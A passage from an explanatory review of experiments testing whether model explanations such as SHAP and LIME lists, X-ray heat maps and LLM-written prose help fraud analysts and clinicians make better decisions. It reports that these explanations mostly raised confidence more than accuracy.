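| With TreeInterpreter list | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME list | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
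| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the analysts lost accuracy when they saw the score and seemed to recover much of it when they also saw the lists, but none of the differences between the lists and the score alone was statistically significant. In the second study, with 500 payments for each row, this apparent benefit disappeared. The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, while the lists slowed them down without improving their decisions. Lists of random features did about as well as the real lists.

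Accuracy is a poor measure in the second study, because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time. Revenue lost is a better measure because it counts the cost of each mistake, and it shows no benefit from the lists either. The study had only three analysts, who saw the different lists one after another, so the results may partly reflect practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the lists.

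The largest of these experiments used heat maps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Each clinician was assigned three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

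| Model | Change with prediction alone | Change with prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points (the figures in the table are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave clinicians worse off than with no model.

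One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that highlighted bones instead of lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. A clinician had to notice this, work out that the model was using age and then distrust the diagnosis. With a weighted list that had "age over 80" at the top, clinicians wouldn't have had to work out that the model was using age, but this experiment can't show whether they would then have overruled it.

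### Feeling sure

People often like explanations that don't help them. In the second fraud study, analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP lists, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The revenue figures don't justify this extra confidence. When the lists were random or irrelevant, analysts rated the information they had much lower, but their decisions were about as good.

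*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on a model whether or not it was right. Kaur and colleagues found that people who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. This result was exploratory, but it is another reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence that an explanation works.

### Recent evidence

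Studies and reviews from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people usually benefit from seeing a model's prediction, and adding an explanation has a small or uncertain effect. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without a model and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding heat maps raised this to 88.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

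There is less evidence on weighted lists for tabular data. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds too little evidence to say how feature-based explanations affect accuracy, particularly with this kind of data. In some of the experiments it cites, people made better decisions with explanations than with predictions alone. It also cites a trend towards people relying too much on feature-based explanations when the model was wrong.

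Explanations written by language models have not clearly done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a model's prediction were more accurate than the model. The share was similar among people given neutral written explanations and lower among those given persuasive ones. These explanations were prose, not weighted lists, but the result shows that a more convincing explanation can leave people worse at correcting a model.

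Some studies report favourable results and others unfavourable ones partly because their comparison groups differ. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with a model and its SHAP explanations than from their own knowledge. No group saw the model's predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the whole improvement.

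Whether an explanation helps also depends on whether it gives people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments by estimating how much an explanation could add to the information already reflected in people's decisions. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. For the second task, the reanalysis found that the explanations contained little that people had missed.

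The older results also fit this. The workers in the LIME study already knew which words had to do with religion, and they learned from the lists which words the classifier used, so they could combine the two. The fraud analysts already had the transaction details, and six highlighted features gave them little new evidence of fraud. In interviews, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and for a screen that brought the relevant details together. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss, and then choosing explanations that supply it.
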